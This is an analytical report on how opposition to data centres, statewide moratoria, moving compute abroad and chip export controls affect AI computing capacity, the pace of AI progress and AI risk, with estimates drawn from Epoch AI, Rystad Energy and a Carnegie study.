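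Companies kept leasing data centre capacity even where the state government had intervened. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports figures from the consultancy DatacenterHawk for July to September 2026, when companies leased a record 18 GW worldwide. Three of the four busiest markets were Austin, Dallas–Fort Worth and West Texas, although the Texas grid audit began in August. Leased capacity may not get built, but tenants evidently did not expect the audit to last.

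In 2025, 26% of the projects due were late, according to Hiar, but developers still brought a record amount of capacity online. Sightline Climate's forecast that 30–50% of 2026's projects would be late therefore does not by itself show that the boom has stalled. Axios reports that Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database in February. Opposition was only one of the causes of lateness that Sightline named, and even if it caused the whole increase from 2025 to 2026, it would account for between 4 and 24 percentage points.

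When computing capacity grows this fast, a modest loss is soon recovered. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. The estimate measures computing power rather than electricity. If American additions grew at the same rate, a cut of 3% would put them about twelve days behind schedule, and a cut of 9% about five weeks. The five-week delay would grow into months only if opponents stopped a larger share of new capacity each year.

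### Power, approvals or chips

In late 2026, the main limit on new American capacity is how fast developers can get electricity to a finished building. CBRE calls power and the time it takes to deliver infrastructure the most decisive factors in choosing a site, although it now considers local approval just as critical. Rystad Energy estimates that slow construction will push nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past the planned year. Only 16% of the planned capacity that it expects to be built still needs approval, so politicians can no longer easily stop the rest.

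A lack of money is not yet limiting data-centre construction. Fortune (2026) reports that Moody's expects the six largest American data-centre companies to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027, about a quarter more than in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that spending by five of the largest would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They and others are borrowing to cover the gap, and companies issued $250 billion of AI-related bonds in the first half of the year.

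It is harder to judge whether chips limit American capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that factories could not make as many chips as customers wanted in 2025, because there was too little high-bandwidth memory and too little capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. American data centres are probably not waiting for chips, however. If they were, finished buildings with power would stand empty while their owners looked for tenants, and the vacancy figures suggest that this is not happening. This is good evidence but not proof, because a tenant can lease space and leave it half full. Most likely, chip production limits the world total while power limits how much of it the United States can install. An American campaign could then reduce American capacity without reducing the world's, because the chips can go abroad.

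A shortage of power also limits what a campaign achieves by stopping one project. When a developer leaves the queue for a grid connection, the electricity reserved for it becomes available to the next project in line, perhaps in another county. The result is mostly a delay while the utility revises its plans. This is a reason to expect that closer to 80% than 20% of the blocked capacity will be built elsewhere, as long as some towns on the same grid still welcome data centres.

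A refusal does more to reduce total computing capacity when it blocks a project's power supply. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI that was to generate its own electricity with fuel cells. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that this could contribute to a delay of years. The campus has no place in a grid queue for another developer to take over, and its 2.5 GW is more than half of the capacity that Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in 2025. Generating power on site gives officials another permit to refuse, even though it is meant to free developers from slow utilities.

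### Does opposition slow the whole pipeline?

Counting stopped projects one at a time may miss a general slowdown. Fortune (2026) argued in August that a thousand local objections, each reasonable by itself, add up to a national limit on building. Opposition is widespread enough for this to be possible. Heatmap News estimates that about $1 trillion of data-centre investment faces sustained or meaningful local opposition. Cleanview estimates that it will cost about the same amount to build and equip all the data centres that developers started in 2026.

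Opposition to data centres could delay even projects that nobody opposes, by making lenders more cautious. According to *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, a Swedish business report from Dagens PS, American banks now look more closely at permits and local support before they finance a data centre, because they don't want to spend months on a loan for a project that a council then rejects. If banks delay every loan by a few months, construction would slow even in towns that welcome data centres, and no tracker would record a cancellation. The report also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 will open on time, and about 50% of the capacity planned for 2028. Goldman Sachs still expects data centres' demand for power to more than double, from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027.

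Construction slowed in the summer of 2026. Cleanview found that developers started building 8.4 GW of capacity from July to September, 28% less than in the previous three months, and the number of new buildings fell from 96 to 65. In October they started another 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly figure on record. More than a third of that came from three buildings, one for Anthropic, one for Oracle and OpenAI, and one for Microsoft. If those three had begun a month earlier, the summer decline would have been about 14%. Because the figures depend so heavily on a few start dates, one weak quarter is poor evidence of a lasting slowdown, though a second would be stronger evidence.

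The largest figure in circulation is 38 GW of "stranded" capacity. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026) attributes it to the investment analysts Bernstein Research and applies it to North America. But the figure probably covers the whole world, because the article also puts Bernstein's *global* pipeline at 338 GW and the stranded share at 11%, which comes to about 37 GW. The article also acknowledges that it does not separate projects that opponents blocked for good from those that moved to places with less opposition. The figure therefore cannot replace the estimates in the table, because the formula needs the share that moved.

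Statewide pauses threaten total capacity more than local refusals do, because developers can't avoid them by moving to the next town. Texas is the most important case. Governor Greg Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a new moratorium from 19 January 2027 until the legislature passes protections. Rystad Energy expects this pause to delay about 3 GW if it lasts until new rules take effect in September, or about 7 GW if agencies are then slow to issue approvals. If the state pauses last another year, they would delay more than 10 GW, and the country would have about 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW.

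That is a shortfall of 4%, and Rystad Energy expects most of it to disappear by the end of 2030. The estimate assumes that developers eventually build every delayed project. Some would probably give up after two years of waiting or take their chips to another country, and the United States would permanently lose that capacity. Rystad Energy also expects some developers to file for permits early so they can clear land before a new pause begins, as Microsoft did on a smaller scale in Aurora.

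## When computing capacity moves abroad

If a company gives up on a site in the United States and moves its chips to Malaysia, Finland or Abu Dhabi, the risk from AI's capabilities may not fall at all. A model trained in Malaysia is as capable as one trained in Ohio, so this risk depends mostly on the world's total computing capacity and who controls it.

### Where AI compute is now

About 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing power, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

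The American share of new computing power has grown during the backlash against data centres. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts it at 60–63% in 2022–2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If campaigns were already driving much capacity abroad, this share would probably have fallen. But chips delivered in early 2026 mostly went into buildings that officials had approved at least a year earlier, so the figures cannot yet reflect the surge in cancellations in 2026.

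A country can host chips that it neither owns nor uses. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and some of that compute is in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent many of the largest systems remotely, so a Chinese company can train a model on American chips in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 AI chips, including chips rented in this way. It names remote access and smuggling as the two largest sources of uncertainty in this figure.

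### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, partly because they use so much water and electricity, and began accepting applications again in 2022. Developers had been adding roughly 150 MW a year, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. *Building Green Data Centres* (Rajah & Tann, 2022) cites a government figure of about 1,000 MW for the city's capacity in 2021. Capacity still grew after the pause began because companies kept opening centres approved before 2019, including one of Google's in August 2022, according to a market report by JLL. The Edge Singapore puts the resulting ceiling on capacity at 1,400 MW.

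Since the pause ended, the government has rationed new capacity. In August 2026 it provisionally gave four operators 50 MW each (AsiaOne's *4 data centre operators chosen to expand at Jurong Island* (2026)). The applicants wanted far more, and the rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore (Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026)).

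Johor's data centre capacity grew rapidly over the same years. *Can the data centre goldrush go green*, by the law firm Mallesons, reports a rise from 10 MW to between 1,600 and 2,000 MW in four years, but the 10 MW was already running, while the later figure includes projects that were only planned. The market researchers at DC Byte (2024) also included early-stage projects when they put Johor above 1,500 MW in February 2024. Actual use is much lower. Data centres in the whole of Malaysia drew 850 MW in 2025, just over half of what officials had approved, according to *Malaysia data centre boom enters 'reset mode' as resource, funding realities bite* in The Business Times.

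By a rough calculation, Singapore's policy could explain about half of this, or all of it if the rationing after 2022 had the same effect as the three-year pause. If developers would otherwise have kept adding 150 MW a year, the pause prevented about 450 MW of new capacity, or about half of what Malaysia's data centres drew in 2025. With the rationing included, the total by the end of 2025 would be about 900 MW. Both figures are upper limits, because Singapore kept opening centres that it had already approved.

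Johor would have attracted data centres anyway. Building one costs about $7 million per megawatt in Malaysia and $12 million in Singapore, according to Gupta's *Malaysia’s data centre pipeline beats neighbours, but Singapore will keep premium status*, which reports research by the bank JPMorgan. Malaysia also offers large tax allowances. Its planned projects total nearly 13 GW. Singapore would have needed more than 80 years to add that much at its old pace, so most of it must be new demand, much of it for AI. However, a lot of the planned capacity may never open. *Singapore’s limited data centre capacity could drive more demand to Johor*, in The Independent Singapore, reports that Fitch counts only about 2.5 GW of planned capacity in Malaysia.

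The Business Times' *Singapore plays premium data centre game as Johor, Batam take on scale* describes how Singapore concentrates on services that need very fast responses, or data that must stay in the country, while its neighbours build the big campuses. A moratorium meant to reduce AI risk would ideally do the opposite, because frontier training needs big campuses and can take place almost anywhere.

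Opposition has since spread to Johor. Protests over a data-centre complex there were the first of their kind in Malaysia, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Johor's state government has banned the two types of data centre that use the most water, and Malaysia now fines operators that reserve much more electricity than they use. If the places that receive relocated projects also begin to refuse them, less of the capacity that campaigners block will be built elsewhere.

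### Ireland and the Netherlands

In Ireland, the electricity grid limited new data centres. After the energy regulator tightened its rules in 2021, the grid operator, EirGrid, in effect stopped offering new connections to data centres around Dublin, and expected the halt to last until about 2028. Consumption still rose because developers with existing contracts kept building and filling their sites. Data centres used 14% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 and 21% in 2023, according to the Central Statistics Office. A halt to new connections can take years to reduce growth, which gives developers time to find sites in other countries.

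The Dutch limits followed a campaign against a single project. Meta wanted to build a data centre of about 200 MW on farmland at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. The council approved it in December 2021, but a local party that opposed it won the municipal election three months later, and Meta withdrew that summer. The national government meanwhile restricted data centres that cover more than 10 hectares and draw at least 70 MW, except in two northern municipalities that already had large campuses. Developers could therefore still build data centres this large without leaving the Netherlands.

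Meta announced a large campus at Talavera de la Reina, Spain, in early 2022, at about the time it paused Zeewolde. Companies take many months to choose a site, so Meta was probably already planning both, and the timing is weak evidence of relocation. Relocation is harder to detect from Ireland and the Netherlands than from Singapore because a developer turned away in Dublin or Zeewolde can choose among many European countries, and no single neighbour received enough of the demand to stand out.

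None of these countries is a close model for the United States. Singapore's neighbours could absorb 150 MW a year without much trouble, whereas Rystad Energy expects American developers to add about 30 GW a year.

### What limits a move abroad

Developers care more about how soon a data centre can open than about cheap power or low taxes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life, accounting for equipment, construction, electricity, taxes and the wait before it opens. In the United States, such a centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose from various setbacks.

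| Setback | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | about $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, of which buyers bear 60% | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a centre of this size earns nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. Cheap land and labour save little by comparison, since computing equipment makes up about 80% of the upfront cost and its price is similar everywhere.

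In the model, getting from approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These small differences matter, because a one-year delay would move the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A year-long national moratorium could therefore make some projects more profitable to build abroad. A town's moratorium would rarely do so, because a developer can usually move to another American site.

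The model is less informative about the campaigns. Its timelines begin at approval and leave out early land permits and planning, when opponents stop most of the projects they block. It also covers a data centre too small for frontier training and relies mainly on public data. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

A country can also rank high in the model without having room for much of what the United States would otherwise build. Rystad Energy expects Americans to add 30 GW of data centres each year. Running at full power all year, those 30 GW would use about 260 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, nearly a third of the just over 800 TWh that the Gulf states generated in 2023. Transformers and gas turbines are scarce worldwide, and Malaysia's data-centre industry faces a $20 billion funding gap. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists the sizes of planned multi-gigawatt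 projects outside the United States and Europe that add up to almost 24 GW, less than one year of the expected American additions. *Compute Forecast* also warns that these projects may be less likely to get built.

Some inference has to stay near its users. Distance matters little for most uses of AI today, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect robots, self-driving cars and live translation to need data centres nearby, and privacy laws require some data to stay in the country. Training has no such constraints, so a national halt would probably push training abroad first.

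### The Gulf

The UAE is the most obvious alternative to the United States. Its government can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first and can override local opposition. OpenAI plans a campus there, Stargate UAE. Saudi Arabia has set aside $40 billion for AI investment, and Asterisk cites a forecast that data-centre capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. But Cleanview found that American developers started building 4.6 GW in October 2026 alone. The Gulf could take a few of the largest training campuses, enough to matter for AI risk, but not most of the American construction pipeline.

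War has made the Gulf a less attractive place for data centres. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, and its military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. By one estimate, the price of insuring $100 million of Gulf property against war rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million. In the Carnegie model, a short war would leave returns in the UAE 1.7% below those in the United States, and a long one would leave them 7.8% below and drop the UAE to sixth place.

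Phillips-Robins and colleagues also worry about the Gulf governments' ties to China and interest in using AI for surveillance. A campaign that pushed a frontier developer from Texas to Abu Dhabi could therefore increase the risk of extreme concentration of power without reducing the compute available for training.

### Controlling chips instead of buildings

Thousands of places can host a data centre, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A company that cannot buy TSMC's chips has few alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

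Smugglers also get around chip controls. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute, but only about 4% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. These figures don't show how much the controls stop, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market. Even with the smuggling, China has only about a seventh of the United States' AI compute, though it generates more than twice as much electricity.

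Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often avoid the controls by renting American chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then issued a rule intended to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits (BIS, 2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips need roughly 1 MW, including cooling.

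Operators cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several sites, because it counts the combined capacity of linked data centres. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such a customer (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Some operators that already serve such customers need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)). A zoning board, by contrast, can refuse a data centre but usually cannot choose which companies use its chips.

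Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the rule to slow its work considerably. It usually releases a major model every six months, but a person familiar with the company said the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall, and its next flagship model might slip to mid-2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

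This forecast comes from an unnamed source and concerns a complete cut-off, which may not happen because the bureau will decide on licences case by case. Moonshot is also unusually exposed because it prefers to rent abroad. The policy consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips. Even so, the forecast is better evidence that losing compute can delay an advanced developer than any cancelled data centre so far, because developers can usually find other capacity after a cancellation and Moonshot apparently cannot.

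The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that its regulations did not cover computing services, and had asked Congress for a law to change this. Enforcement depends on other governments. The think tank Pacific Forum argues that Malaysia's choices about AI infrastructure will help determine whether American controls remain effective. Malaysia has said that data centres there must disclose their imports of AI chips. Meanwhile, Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

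The rule does little to stop American companies from moving computing capacity abroad. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. If Microsoft lost a site in Ohio, it could send the same chips to Johor, Malaysia. The federal moratorium bill contains export controls meant to prevent this, which local campaigns cannot impose.

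### What relocation does to oversight

A government has more power over a data centre in its own territory than over one abroad. It can send inspectors, tax the operator, set conditions on how companies use the chips and, in an emergency, order a shutdown. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a company is easier to regulate once it has already invested in a country. Asterisk makes this loss of power a central objection to an American moratorium. It expects construction to move to places with weaker environmental rules, and the United States to lose the leverage it gets from hosting data centres.

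The objection is strongest for emergencies and inspections. If a frontier developer lost control of a model running in Abu Dhabi, American officials would need the UAE's cooperation to enter the building or cut its power. The host would also gain bargaining power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a country with a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take that compute offline.

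For most other rules, a data centre's location matters less. The United States could still require safety tests from OpenAI or Anthropic if they trained their models in Finland, because both are American companies. When the government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off access to two models, the order applied to the company rather than to a data centre. The United States would also keep its power over Nvidia's chips, although Asterisk warns that lasting controls encourage China to develop its own chips. Relocation would weaken American oversight much more if the developer, as well as its computers, came under another country's control.

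Computing capacity is unlikely to move abroad quickly without a national halt. Europe 2031 assumes that in 2031 China will own about 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, which leaves the United States with nearly 70%. Local refusals would have to become far more effective to reduce that share substantially.

A complete national halt could reduce the American share much faster, because the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the United States, with 72% of the total, added nothing while compute in every other country kept growing at that rate, the American share would fall to 44% after one year and 19% after two. The real decline would be slower, since a ban on new projects might let developers finish the 58 GW of data centres already under construction, and other countries would struggle to find enough electricity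 to grow that fast. Even so, the United States would have only a few years to use its position as the main host to negotiate rules with other governments. Its influence over the supply of chips would probably last longer.

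## From less computing power to slower AI and lower risk

If campaigns leave AI companies with less compute than they planned, AI should improve more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on what the companies would have done with the missing compute. Whether the slowdown makes anyone safer depends on what people do with the extra time.

### What compute does for a model

More compute makes AI more capable by allowing bigger training runs, more experiments and more inference. More inference also lets a company run more *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Better algorithms can replace some of this compute. A training method that needs half as many calculations for the same result helps a company as much as doubling its chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that such discoveries make training compute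 about 3.5 times as effective each year, although its data fit anything from 2 to 37 times. A ban on building data centres does not forbid this research, but slows it if researchers have to wait for chips.

Whitfill and colleagues built a simple mathematical model that includes both effects. They measure capability by *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, judged by how long a person would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

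*time horizon = F(A × C)*

*speed at which A improves ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>*

C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The function F converts the product of A and C into a time horizon. A higher β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. If E grows at a steady rate, A soon does too, at λ/β times that rate. One estimate for OpenAI puts this ratio at about 0.95, so algorithms improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows. Slower growth in compute therefore slows both training and algorithmic progress. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too, so it doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven.

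To check part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Those trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was close to linear on a logarithmic scale. It flattened slightly for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

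The equations leave out human researchers. With them included, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. More seriously, the model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that extra compute hardly matters. Such a singularity has become harder to rule out. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month. But coding agents also run on chips, so automated research could make AI companies more dependent on data centres.

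### Would companies cut training or inference?

The largest training runs need the largest sites. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on trends in training, compares the roughly 24,000 chips on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones planned for Abilene in 2026, a 160-fold rise in raw computing power in four years. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites of xAI, Amazon and Anthropic, Microsoft, and Meta have all held it. If a campaign forced a company to replace the next record site with one half the size, that company's largest site would be set back by about seven months.

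No campaign against data centres is known to have slowed AI by limiting computing power. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 GW running in Abilene and six more American sites under active construction, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Masley says that no blocked project was a frontier training campus. Project Jupiter in New Mexico may be an exception, because the rejection of its gas pipeline could delay it by years. Its 2.5 GW is a lot even for OpenAI, whose Stargate programme should exceed 9 GW in total by 2029. However, nobody has cancelled the project, and OpenAI could use it for inference as easily as for training.

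A frontier developer that loses a site can also rent somebody else's. Anthropic now uses Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that its competitor xAI built. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and they have the money to outbid many of the other users. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Our latest work*. Both are growing faster than the world's supply of compute, so other customers are getting a smaller share.

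This protection is temporary. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that the leading developers will take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, after which their compute can grow only about as fast as total production. Blocking a gigawatt of data centres in 2029 could therefore slow frontier AI more than blocking a gigawatt in 2026.

When an AI company runs short of computing power, it must choose between serving customers and training its next model. Compute was already scarce in the spring of 2026, when Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, developers suspect that a shortage led AI companies to limit customers' usage and block some outside tools. Epoch AI has estimated that AI companies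 could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slows, by giving training a larger share.

Masley concludes that restrictions on data centres mostly make AI slower and more expensive for the public while training continues. He considers this bad for safety, because the models keep improving while ordinary people get less experience of what they can do. The effect on price should be brief, though. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling by a factor of 13 each year, so a shortage that doubled the price would set users back only about three months.

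But a developer can't divert computing power from inference for long, because customers pay for the next data centre. Some inference is also part of research, as with the coding agents at OpenAI. A shortage of a few months would probably hurt customers and smaller firms first, while one of several years would affect training too.

### How long a shortfall delays progress

A rule of thumb turns missing capacity into lost time. Suppose that capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown since 2024. If campaigns remove a share *x* of the total, the remaining 1 − *x* has to grow back to the level that the total would otherwise have reached. The time this takes is:

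*delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − x)) / ln(2.5)*

At other growth rates, the 2.5 changes accordingly. The slower capacity grows, the longer a shortfall takes to make up.

| Share of capacity missing | Growth of 1.5-fold a year | Growth of 2.5-fold a year | Growth of fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 3 months | 6 weeks | 3½ weeks |
| 50% | 21 months | 9 months | 5 months |

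The last column is relevant if training compute keeps growing as it has since 2020, about fivefold a year.

In the formula, *x* is a share of total capacity, not of one year's construction. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the past year's additions make up 60% of the total. The middle estimate for the early 2026 rate of cancellations is 9% of American additions. Stopping that share for one year would therefore leave the country's total capacity 5.4% short and about three weeks behind. If opponents stopped 9% every year, the shortfall would approach 9% of the total and the delay five weeks.

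The formula also assumes that the percentage shortfall stays constant as capacity grows. This is reasonable if companies invest in proportion to the revenue from the compute they already have. If they build the lost sites later, on top of their other plans, the delay shrinks and may disappear. The formula further assumes that the missing compute would have been as useful to frontier AI as the average. It therefore overstates the effect of losing an ordinary server building and understates the effect of losing a record-sized training site.

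Finally, the six-week estimate assumes that capability depends on compute alone. If algorithms kept making compute 3.5 times as effective each year despite the shortage, a 10% shortfall in compute would delay AI progress by only about two and a half weeks. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the delay is the full six weeks because less compute means fewer experiments and therefore worse algorithms.

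A lasting cut in the growth rate of computing capacity causes much more delay than a one-off loss of capacity. A tenfold rise takes 2.5 years if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and 3.3 years if it doubles each year. A hundredfold rise takes 5 years at the faster rate and 6.6 years at the slower one. But to cut growth from 2.5-fold to twofold, campaigns would have to leave capacity 20% below trend after one year, 36% after two and 49% after three. In Rystad Energy's scenario of long pauses in Texas, the United States is only 4% short at the end of 2029.

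Growth may slow for other reasons. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes the fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 to doubts about revenue rather than to the backlash or the November elections. It cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion from it. As the table shows, slower growth would make each percentage point of lost capacity cause a longer delay. This effect is probably outweighed by the lower chance of losing capacity, because a company that cannot afford to fill a site loses nothing when a council refuses permission for it.

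### A one-year ban in one state

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, estimates that a one-year ban on data centres in one state delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who reports the figure, says it assumes nobody builds any of the blocked data centres elsewhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, so the true delay should be shorter.

By the formula above, a delay of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to a shortfall of 0.05–0.1% of capacity, which is close to what one would expect from a ban in New York. The title of Izaguirre (2026), *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, suggests that there was little to stop. The state's large facilities have 205 MW, or 0.3% of the 65 GW operating in the United States. If New York would have kept this share of new construction, and the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, a year's ban would leave the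 world about 0.14% short, which means a delay of 13 hours.

Narayanan's figure looks too low for most other states. If a state with a fiftieth of American capacity banned new data centres for a year, the world would be almost 0.9% short of computing power, and AI would be delayed by three and a half days. Texas has much more capacity. Lacalle (2026) says in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, a polemic against the campaigns, that the pause there put almost 20% of the American pipeline at risk of delay. If a ban stopped all of that for a year and nobody replaced it, AI would be delayed by about five weeks. The delay would be 12 days under Rystad Energy's estimate of a 4% shortfall, which allows for projects already under way.

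A delay of 5 to 10 hours could still be right for an average state if only about a tenth of the lost compute would have contributed to frontier progress. That is possible because the leading developers use a small share of all compute and can protect their training runs well. Even under the assumptions least favourable to Narayanan's estimate, a one-year ban in any single state would delay frontier progress by weeks at most.

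### Forecasts with slower growth in compute

Campaigns would matter more if they slowed the whole investment cycle. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute would soon grow more slowly because of longer *lead times*, the time between planning an AI project and releasing the resulting model. Buying chips for an existing building takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

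Investors prefer to see what one expansion earns before they pay for a much bigger one, so a longer lead time for one expansion delays every expansion that follows. When Epoch AI made the forecast, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would have arrived around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

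Local opposition could lengthen lead times further. If hearings, lawsuits and reviews added six months to every tenfold expansion, growth would fall from 2.5-fold to about 2.1-fold a year. Developers could avoid some of this delay by applying for permits before they have funding. They can also build very quickly, as xAI did when it finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days.

The predicted slowdown has not yet appeared in frontier AI. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing faster than it was when Epoch AI made its forecast, and the largest data centres are still getting bigger. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the effect of lead times could be half as large as it estimated.

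Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress, using OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, in which growth slows around 2028. In their forecast, agents that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, they arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests. The most difficult milestones are delayed most because more of the work towards them falls in the slow period. The delays are longer if additional compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening among the largest models may indicate. In that case, week-long tasks are delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast.

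These are the longest delays of any estimate, and they result from many years of slower growth throughout a company's research. They give an idea of what a national limit on computing capacity could do if it lasted into the 2030s, but they do not apply to a wave of cancellations that companies make up for within months.

### Does delay lower the risk?

The case for delay is that safety work needs time more than it needs chips. Researchers have to learn how to test and control models more capable than today's, legislatures have to pass laws, and governments have to negotiate treaties. More chips don't speed up lawmaking. If dangerous systems arrive a year later, researchers, legislatures and governments have another year to do this work.

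Criminals can misuse *open-weight models* because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. That is roughly how long companies have to find and repair flaws in their software with the strongest models before criminals get something similar without restrictions. A compute shortage that slowed all developers would give companies more time, but one that slowed only the leading developers would give them less, because the others would catch up.

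Critics of moratoria question how the delay would be used. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that a moratorium works only if officials use it to gather data, improve transparency and bring legislators, companies and residents together. New York is using its pause to study the grid, water and air, none of which affects how dangerous a model is. Safety researchers already at work would benefit from any delay, even an unnoticed one. But a legislature is unlikely to act differently because models are three weeks less advanced than they would have been. A declared national halt would be easier to use, because everyone would know when it began and what had to happen before it ended.

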